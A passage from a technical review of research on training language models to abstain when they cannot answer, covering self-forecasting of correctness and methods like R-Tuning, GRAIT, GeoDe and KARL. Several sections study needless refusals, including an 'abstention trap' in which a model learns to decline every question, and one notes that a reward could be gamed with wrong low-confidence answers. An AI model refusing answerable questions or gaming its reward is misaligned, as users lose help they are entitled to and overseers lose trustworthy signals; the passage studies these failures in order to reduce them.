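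The directions also overlap. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model stopped expressing doubt about a question on an invented film character and made up an actress who had supposedly played her. The cosine similarities between the most effective directions were small, at 0.09 to 0.19, but two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

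The pairs for missing knowledge differ in a name, as with the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*, so they can't isolate a new combination. Some of the ambiguous pairs are more informative. The question "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without "2006", because more than one film has that title, but it still contains no unfamiliar words. Itai and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups of activations were relative to the spread within each group. This ratio reached 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for invented things, but did not rise noticeably in the middle layers for ambiguous questions. The activations were easier to separate when a single phrase carried the reason to abstain than when the reason lay in how familiar words fitted together. Steering still worked for ambiguous questions, so the model must represent at least something related to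 the ambiguity.

Other research shows that activations can reflect how familiar words combine. "The soup ate the cook" has the same words as "The cook ate the soup", but describes an impossible event. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that probes could distinguish plausible events from impossible ones like this almost perfectly, but did less well when the implausible event was merely unlikely. A probe trained on one type of event worked only partly on the other. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found different directions that separate probable events from improbable ones, improbable from impossible, and impossible from inconceivable. Positions along the first direction closely matched people's ratings of how likely an event was.

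Plausibility differs from novelty. A cow jumping over the moon is impossible but familiar from a nursery rhyme, while an ordinary event may never have appeared in any text. A detector based on plausibility would flag the cow and miss the ordinary event. It would also miss most questions that ask for a fact the model hasn't learned about a familiar person, since it is plausible, for example, that Karpathy wrote a paper.

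### Matching the atoms

To find out whether a signal tracks a combination or only its parts, an experimenter needs the same atoms in both seen and unseen pairings. Training a small model on invented people makes this possible:

| | Birthplace | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | In training | Absent |
| Boris | Absent | In training |

If every fact appears equally often in training, the model also sees both names and both relations equally often. The absent facts differ only in that their name and relation never appear together in training.

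A detector that just adds a score for the name, $u$, to a score for the relation, $v$, can't succeed on this test, because the seen and absent pairings have the same total:

$$\underbrace{u(\text{Anna})+v(\text{birthplace})+u(\text{Boris})+v(\text{employer})}_{\text{seen}}=\underbrace{u(\text{Anna})+v(\text{employer})+u(\text{Boris})+v(\text{birthplace})}_{\text{absent}}.$$

The two groups therefore have the same average, and AUROC within the block is exactly 0.5. To see why, call the average $m$, and write the absent scores as $m\pm a$ and the seen ones as $m\pm b$. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the higher absent score beats both seen scores and the lower one loses to both. If $b$ is larger, each absent score beats one seen score and loses to the other. Either way, the absent pairing wins two of the four comparisons. (If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the ties count as half and give the same result.)

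A detector that combines the scores in another way, such as taking the higher of the two, might do better than chance in one block by luck. Training a second model with the seen and absent facts swapped controls for this. If a detector's scores depend only on the separate names and relations, any advantage it has in the first model becomes an equal disadvantage in the second.

The probe also has to be tested on names and relations that weren't in its own training examples. Otherwise it could memorize that "Anna" with "employer" belongs to the absent group, even if the model's activations contain no general sign of novelty. Since the relation often comes after the name, the probe should use the activations at the end of the question.

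Researchers could run a less controlled version on existing models whose training text is public. Srinivas and colleagues checked names against the Pile, and the same kind of index can count how often two names occur near each other, as QuCo-RAG does for OLMo-2. Researchers could then choose pairs of equally common names, some that occur together and some that don't. The pairs that don't would be less reliable than in a model trained from scratch, because the index could miss paraphrases and indirect mentions.

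In the table, a model can't work out Anna's employer from the other facts, so it should abstain on both absent pairings. A signal that separated these pairings from the seen ones could therefore be marking only missing facts. To tell whether it marks new combinations, the experimenter would also need to test absent combinations that the model can answer, such as two-hop questions made from facts it learned separately. To be useful for abstention, the signal would have to be strong for the missing facts and weak for the two-hop questions that the model answers correctly.

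## Whether models can forecast their own failures

Researchers have trained models to predict how often they will answer a question correctly. If these predictions were accurate for new combinations, a model could answer the questions it can handle and decline the rest, without having to detect that any combination was new. Detecting novelty isn't enough to make that choice, because it doesn't show whether the model's answer will be right.

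### Confidence before and after an attempt

A model can state its confidence at different points, and the meaning of that confidence depends on when the model states it. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's written reasoning and $\hat y$ its answer, with $c=1$ if the answer is correct.

| When the model gives its confidence | Quantity it estimates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before trying | $P(c=1\mid x)$ | How often its attempts at this question succeed |
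| After reasoning and answering | $P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat y)$ | Whether this attempt succeeded |
| On seeing a finished answer without the reasoning | $P(c=1\mid x,\hat y)$ | Whether that answer is right |

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. Before it tries, the best possible forecast is 50%. Afterwards, its confidence should ideally be close to 100% if the solution is right and close to 0% if it's wrong.

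Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied the first and last of these. For finished answers, they showed a model its own answer and took the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they called P(True). For forecasts, they trained the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. A model with 52 billion parameters learned this from trivia questions alone, or from four kinds of task. These are the AUROC figures for separating questions it usually got right from the others:

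| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The forecasts transferred to new tasks to some extent, but the percentages were often much too low there. They also changed with the material in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the forecast rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question. The topic was the same in both cases, so the forecast can't have depended on the topic alone.

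### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what this kind of training teaches. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from categories not used in training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

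Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a forecast read from their activations had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers then compared the forecasts with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option. With $M$ options and $H(p)$ the entropy of the model's probabilities,

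$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}.$$

Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model is reliably wrong. If a question has four options and the model gives 97% probability to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Many of its forecasts were far too high on questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, unlike the medical topics.

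Tests across datasets support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on arithmetic, but their forecasts followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. Forecasts from models trained on science or medicine followed consistency more closely on every dataset. Forecasts for individual questions also came closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

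Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, in which an observer learns from past results what someone is good at. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects. Accuracy tracking developed later and worked only on questions similar to those in training.

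So the signal that transfers is how strongly the model favors one answer. This would help with new combinations if the model doesn't strongly favor one answer when it can't combine the facts. It wouldn't help with overshadowing, where the model confidently answers a more common question instead. The study used only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and didn't test new combinations separately.

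### Reading its own state or knowing which topics are hard

A model can get good scores for its forecasts without using any information about its own state. Suppose it answers 90% of geography questions and 30% of chemistry questions correctly, and the test has equal numbers of both. If it forecasts 90% for every geography question and 30% for every chemistry question, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, although its forecasts don't distinguish the geography questions it will get wrong from those it will get right.

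Now suppose that it also answers 90% of history questions correctly, but only 40% of new questions that combine history with geography. A forecaster that has learned only which topics are hard would still predict about 90% for all of these. It would be 50 points too high on average, and it would give the model no reason to answer some and decline others. A forecaster that read the model's state could do better if, for example, the state differed when the model failed to retrieve the second fact. (A forecaster could also learn that questions joining two topics often fail, but a rule based on that would decline the 40% along with the rest.)

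Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call the reliance on topics a domain shortcut. They also describe a shortcut based on the type of question, since a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by guessing. To estimate how much a forecast owes to the model's own state, they subtract the performance that information about the question can achieve alone:

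$$A(\text{model})\approx A(\text{question and model})-A(\text{question}).$$

Researchers found that existing methods rely heavily on the question, and that the performance they get from it doesn't carry over well to other kinds of data.

Another test is to have a different model make the forecast. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5 72B's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well, and these figures don't show that either model had much skill at forecasting. Predictions about finished answers provide better evidence. A small model trained on the past results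 of eight models predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when trained on that model's results alone. A record of which answers tend to be right therefore seems to matter more than access to the model that gave them.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. Models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions (about 80% of factual ones), so a forecaster can do well at predicting one model's success by estimating another's. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's, then tested them only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for all three models and all three datasets, but no advantage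 on mathematics.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect on trivia with two models trained on different text. One model's average forecast of its chance of answering correctly was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other got right. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%.

These results suggest that models have some information about what they can recall, but the results are less encouraging about whether models can forecast what they can work out. A question that combines known facts in a new way requires a model to recall the facts and work out the answer. If the facts are easy to recall but hard to combine, the mathematics results may be a better guide to whether a model can forecast its own failures.

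### Forecasting first or trying first

*CALIBER* trains a model to give its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. For each training problem, the model makes several attempts. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the share that succeed and $c$ the result of a single attempt, 1 or 0. The rewards for the two estimates are

$$R_{\text{before}}=1-\big(p_{\text{before}}-\hat p(x)\big)^2,\qquad R_{\text{after}}=1-\big(p_{\text{after}}-c\big)^2.$$

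The model also gets a reward for being right, since otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

The early estimate was difficult to train. All attempts at a problem share the same target, so if the model gives nearly the same forecast each time, the reward hardly varies and the model learns little from it. When the researchers used all the rewards from the start, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values. They therefore trained the early estimate alone for the first 400 of the 500 training steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

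The training data consisted of 30,000 maths problems, but the tests included three other kinds of question. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models almost always got wrong. The table shows the confidence CALIBER gives after answering, next to a simplified version of an earlier method, CoCA-lite, which gives its confidence only before reasoning:

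| Test and model size | Answers right (CALIBER) | Calibration error, after | AUROC, after | Calibration error, before only | AUROC, before only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 38% | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| GPQA, 30B | 58% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63% | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 5% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
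| SimpleQA, 30B | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Confidence given after answering was better in every row. On GPQA, though, the smaller model's calibration was much better than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so an abstention threshold would work poorly there. On SimpleQA, a calibration error of 0.40 with 5% of answers right is consistent with an average confidence of about 45%. Another method had a slightly lower error than the larger model on this test (0.37), but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

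The comparison probably understates how good early forecasts can be. The paper describes no separate first stage of training for CoCA-lite, and in the larger model CoCA-lite's forecasts were almost constant, much like the collapse that the first stage was meant to prevent. The main results also omit scores for CALIBER's own early estimate. On these three tests, the smaller model revised its estimate in the right direction, but only modestly given that it had just worked through the question. On average, it raised the estimate by 5 points for right answers and lowered it by 3.6 for wrong ones.

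Even a perfect early forecast has a limit, however. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions whose chances of success $p$ were spread evenly from 0 to 1. An estimator that knew each question's exact chance, but ignored the answer, was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83. This matches the theoretical value,

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp=\tfrac56,$$

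where $2p$ is the density of chances among right answers and $2p-p^2$ is the share of wrong answers with a lower chance. No early forecast could do better on those questions, because the rest depends on how each attempt turns out.

For new combinations, this favours letting the model try before it decides whether to abstain, especially since written reasoning lets models answer many two-hop questions they would otherwise get wrong. An early forecast could still save time on questions that reasoning won't help, such as those about a fact the model never learned. But a forecast trained on immediate answers will underestimate how often the model succeeds once it has time to reason.

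### Forecasts on questions with several steps

No published study seems to have tested a model's own forecasts on multi-hop questions after checking that it knew each fact. In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered every single-fact question correctly still got only about 60% of the combined questions right without reasoning, so a forecaster that predicted success whenever the model knew the parts would be wrong about the other 40%. The maths word problems in Kadavath and colleagues' tests also combine simple steps, but the researchers didn't check whether the model could do each step separately.

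Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) come closest to testing this in *Operadic consistency*, although they judge answers after the model has given them. They asked twelve models multi-step questions from four datasets. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was a poor guide to accuracy. Models with higher average P(True) weren't reliably more accurate on any dataset. For individual questions, after accounting for other signals, a higher P(True) was associated with slightly higher accuracy on three datasets and slightly lower accuracy on the fourth.

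Comparing a model's direct answer with its step-by-step answer was a better guide to whether the model was right. The researchers asked the whole question, then asked its first part, put the model's answer into the second part, and compared the two final answers. For example, when asked whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to, one model replied "Clark Gable", her co-star. In steps, it named Vivien Leigh and then her two husbands. Adding this comparison to a measure of how well three sampled answers agreed with one another raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by 0.09 to 0.16.

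The two answers can also differ because the model gets the first fact wrong, so a disagreement doesn't always show a failure to combine known facts. The check also misses errors that appear in both answers. When the answers disagree, the step-by-step one may still be right, as it largely was for Vivien Leigh, so the model shouldn't always abstain. Bottman and colleagues relied on human annotators to split the questions, except for reasoning models, for which they used another model to extract the steps from the written reasoning.

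An outside observer may be able to forecast some of these failures before the model answers. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses a model's internal representations of the separate concepts to predict which two-hop queries it will fail, without using the combined query. This suggests that the model's state contains relevant information, but not that the model can use it to forecast failures itself.

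Knowing part of the answer may make a model's confidence less reliable. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Lathkar's finding that when a model answers multi-hop questions using retrieved passages, confirming one intermediate fact can increase the rate of confident wrong answers. The rate falls only once the evidence is complete.

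## Methods for training models to abstain

A model that can predict its own errors still needs an incentive to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests provide no such incentive. A typical test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines work this way. The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer with some false claims.

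They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p>t.$$

With $t=0.75$, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 2 only when the threshold is two-thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

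Under this rule, a model should answer a question that combines concepts in a new way if its answer is 80% likely to be right, and decline a familiar question if its answer is only 60% likely to be right. This requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. If it is 90% confident in its answers to a group of new combinations but gets only 40% right, it will answer them all and lose an average of 1.4 points per question.

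Developers still have to train a model to do well under this grading rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, much as CALIBER does. The methods below train models directly on when to abstain.

### Learning from questions the model got wrong

The simplest approach uses the model's own mistakes. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in three steps:

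1. Ask the model each question in a training set once, and compare its answer with the correct one.
2. Sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.

In another version, the target for the second group is an admission of ignorance without the answer. Later studies that compare their methods with R-Tuning usually use this version.

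The R-Tuning paper measured how well models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, across three models and two datasets. The gain was sometimes large, as with a 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU (68.9 against 51.9 on a scale of 0 to 100), but in several cases it was less than one point.

R-Tuning labels a question "unsure" if the model gets the whole question wrong on one attempt. Some of the training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires several facts, so the label covers both missing facts and failures to combine facts, without distinguishing between them. Suppose a model knows each of two facts 80% of the time, independently, and can combine them in 60% of the cases where it knows both. It would lack at least one fact on 36% of the questions and fail to combine the facts on about 26%,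 so R-Tuning would label about 62% of the questions "unsure".

Zhang and colleagues also measured how surprising the wording of each question was to the original model. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the questions the model got wrong were more surprising on average. A model could therefore learn to abstain based partly on how unusual a question looks. But rare words and new combinations of concepts both make a question surprising, and the averages don't distinguish between them.

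A variant called R-Tuning-U decides which questions to label "unsure" without needing correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and gives that label to the half of the questions with the least consistent answers. This could mislabel overshadowed questions. If the model gives the same wrong answer to one of them all ten times, R-Tuning-U labels it "sure".

### Why borderline questions lead to needless refusals

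R-Tuning can label two questions differently even when the model is equally likely to answer both correctly. If the model has a 50% success rate on each question and is tested once on each, there is a 50% chance that one is labelled as known and the other as unknown. For a success rate of $p$, this chance is $2p(1-p)$, which falls to 18% when $p$ is 0.9.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this a static conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They compared the model's internal representations of questions and found many nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. These conflicts can cause needless refusals even when most of the similar questions have an answer as their target. For example, suppose 40% of a group of similar questions have the target "I don't know". A model that has learned these proportions gives that reply a probability of 40% and divides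 the remaining 60% among possible answers. If the correct answer gets half of that 60%, its probability is 30%, so the most likely reply is "I don't know".

The second kind of conflict develops during training, because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer while the labels still describe the original model. When Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, its performance improved on 69% of the MMLU questions it had mostly got wrong. Any "I don't know" labels on questions it had just learned to answer would have been out of date.

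After training on correctness labels, accuracy reportedly fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a relative drop of more than a third on each.

Their remedy, CRaFT, is more selective about training examples. It trains the model to answer questions on which the model is both accurate and consistent, and to decline those on which it is inaccurate and inconsistent, except any on which it improved during the brief trial training. This should reduce conflicts, but it also leaves out questions the model consistently gets wrong. Users most need the model to avoid these confident errors, which are likely to include overshadowed combinations.

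### Selecting examples by their effect on training

Some of the same researchers went on to develop GRAIT, which looks at how each example would change the model. In training, every example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. If two examples push in similar directions, learning one also helps the model learn the other. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, calculate the gradient $g(x)$ of teaching the model to reply "I don't know" to question $x$. They also calculate the average of these gradients over the questions the model gets wrong, $\bar g_{wrong}$, and over those it gets right, $\bar g_{right}$. Each candidate question then gets two scores:

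$$I_{refuse}(x)=g(x)\cdot\bar g_{wrong},\qquad I_{stable}(x)=g(x)\cdot(\bar g_{wrong}-\bar g_{right}).$$

GRAIT's first score for a question $x$ is high if learning to decline $x$ would help the model decline other questions it gets wrong. GRAIT keeps the questions with the highest first scores. The second score subtracts the unwanted effect on questions the model gets right, and GRAIT gives questions with higher second scores more weight in training.

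These are the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to the reported percentages, giving points per 100 questions for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 33.7 | −32.5 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 42.3 | −0.9 |
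| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.7 | 24.5 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 29.7 |

The untrained model scores best if there is no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the three methods score nearly the same, and GRAIT is clearly ahead only when the penalty is 3 points. GRAIT removed four-fifths of the wrong answers but also a quarter of the right ones. The tradeoff was much better for the older Llama 2 7B, where wrong answers fell from 52.8% to 27.1% and right ones only from 45.6% to 43.5%.

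GRAIT's effect on Llama 3 comes mostly from how it chooses which questions to decline. Without that selection, the model gave 64.1% right answers and 21.4% wrong ones, about the same as R-Tuning. The weighting, meant to prevent needless refusals, raised the share of right answers by less than one point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because examples that taught the model to decline questions it gets wrong nearly always also taught it to decline questions it gets right (a correlation of 0.89). They conclude that they can reduce needless refusals but not eliminate them.

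GRAIT selects better examples but still labels a question by whether the original model failed on it. If questions the model fails for lack of a fact have similar gradients to questions it fails because it can't combine familiar concepts, GRAIT treats them alike.

### Removing the gray zone

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to find the borderline cases. Their method, GeoDe, has four steps:

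1. Ask the model about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and record which ones it gets right.
2. Train a probe to predict this from the activations $x$ at the end of the question. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, with questions it expects the model to get right on one side.
3. Calculate how far each remaining question lies from the boundary,

$$d(x)=\frac{w^{\top}x+b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

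where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and keep only the quarter that lie farthest away on either side.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the correct answer if $d(x)$ is positive and to say "I don't know" if it is negative.

The discarded questions near the boundary are called the "gray zone". In the tenth of the data closest to the boundary, the probe's predictions had an AUROC below 0.6, so labels there were little better than chance.

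The main measure combines how well a model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines the others, on a scale of 0 to 100. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the choice of examples made a modest but consistent difference:

| Training examples | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 |
| Quarter nearest the boundary | 73.2 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Questions with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 |
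| Quarter farthest from the boundary | 77.6 |

For Llama 3 8B, GeoDe raised the score from 74.4 to 77.1. Keeping only the questions on which ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong gave almost half of the improvement over R-Tuning, without a probe.

GeoDe's training label is the probe's prediction, so it can differ from what the model actually did. This corrects for some lucky guesses and formatting errors, but it may miss confident mistakes. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, probes had trouble with wrong answers that came from real associations with a familiar subject. If GeoDe's probe places such a question on the "known" side, the method trains the model to give the correct answer instead of abstaining. A new combination that the model gets right about half the time would probably fall in the gray zone, so the model would not be trained on questions like it.

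The trained Qwen3 model declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense about real things. An and colleagues think familiar concepts make models overconfident, which would be a particular problem when a question combines those concepts in a new way.

### Rewards that follow what the model can do

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by letting the model try different responses and rewarding the better ones. The methods here sample a group of responses to each question and compare each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

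$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that question.

An obvious choice is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, as a method called TruthRL does. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that it can lead to what they call the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions. In a group with six errors and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions score above average. This happens so often that the model learns to abstain in general before it learns which questions it can answer. In one setting it ended up abstaining on every question, which made all the rewards equal, so learning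 stopped.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group:

| Sampled group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | | +1 | −1 |

The reward for abstaining changes as the model learns to answer more questions. If the model can't answer a question at first, abstaining earns +1. If it later produces a correct answer during training, abstaining on the same question earns −1. This works only if the model keeps attempting to answer, because a group of responses made up entirely of abstentions provides no evidence that it has learned the answer.

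To keep it trying, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that abstaining has no advantage over guessing. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and tested it on others from the same set. The last two columns again apply the scoring rule:

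| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL reduced hallucination from 55.3% to 16.7% while slightly increasing the share of right answers. But the model trained only to be right answered 56.3% of questions correctly, so KARL's model abstains on many questions it could have learned to answer. The second stage seems partly responsible. Adding it raised abstentions by 22.6 percentage points, replacing 14.7 points of wrong answers and 7.9 points of right ones. That is still far better than abstaining at random, which would have removed more right answers than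 wrong ones.

Whether KARL beats TruthRL depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the researchers' own reliability measure, which penalizes frequent abstention, KARL beats TruthRL on all four datasets with Llama and on three of the four with Qwen2.5 7B. Under the scoring rule, using the Llama results above, KARL is slightly ahead when an error loses 1 point and behind when it loses 3. With Qwen, KARL is behind in both cases. Qwen gave 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong answers after KARL, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% after TruthRL. A model that always abstains scores zero, and with the 3-point penalty only TruthRL on Llama scored higher, by a small margin. But none of these models was instructed to aim for such a high threshold.

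KARL's reward itself favours answering at fairly low confidence. Take a group of eight in which the other seven responses are all attempts, each with probability $p$ of being right. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if

$$p>(1-p)^7,$$

which is true above about 20%. This helps preserve right answers, but it would be a poor policy for medical questions, where a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

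For a question that combines several facts, KARL's signal depends on whether the model answers correctly at least once in a group of attempts. It rewards abstention in the same way whether the model lacks a fact or fails to combine the facts. Unlike a fixed label, the signal changes when the model learns to combine them.

### Rewarding the model for saying what is missing

A reward can also depend on the reason the model gives for abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) studies questions that are clear but can't be answered from the information given. One asks for $x^2+y$, where $x$ is a positive number with $\cos(\arctan(x))=x$, but never defines $y$. The right response is to say that $y$ is undefined.

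They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Besides a point for using the required format, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
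| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A second model checks the explanation against a reference. On the researchers' own test, the trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly identified what was missing in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 declined 58.4%.

The effect on answerable questions depended on the penalty for declining them:

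| Training | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The final model answered more questions correctly than the original one, but its accuracy was about ten points lower than that of a model trained without unanswerable questions. Some of the questions it declined were presumably too hard for it, so not all of the 20.4% were needless refusals.

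Abstain-R1 uses dataset labels that mark whether a question has an answer, regardless of whether the model can find it. If a question has an answer but the model can't find it, a wrong guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. The model would learn to decline a question about Jane Austen's nonexistent novel about the Eiffel Tower, but to guess how many prime ministers took office between her death and the tower's opening, even if it can't count them correctly.

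### Tracing abstention to training examples

Most models learn some abstention from ordinary fine-tuning, without a special method. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find the training examples that matter most for it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example $z$ with loss $\mathcal{L}(z)$ and a measure $f$ of how likely the model is to abstain on 300 chosen queries, the influence is

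$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ shows which changes to the model's weights would increase abstention, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ shows which would increase the loss on the example. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. If the score is positive, giving the example more weight in training should increase abstention.

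One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its response says that a fictional character's number can't be provided. The question combines two familiar things but has no answer. A low-scoring example asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and its response compares them anyway.

The researchers then tested the ranking on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when the new responses gave an answer. Rewriting randomly chosen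 examples had a smaller effect.

So the ranking is good at finding examples whose responses are worth changing. It is weaker evidence that those examples caused the model's original behaviour, because if they had, removing them should have had a more predictable effect. Similarly, in GRAIT's results, the choice of which questions got "I don't know" as their new response mattered a great deal, while the weight given to those questions mattered very little.

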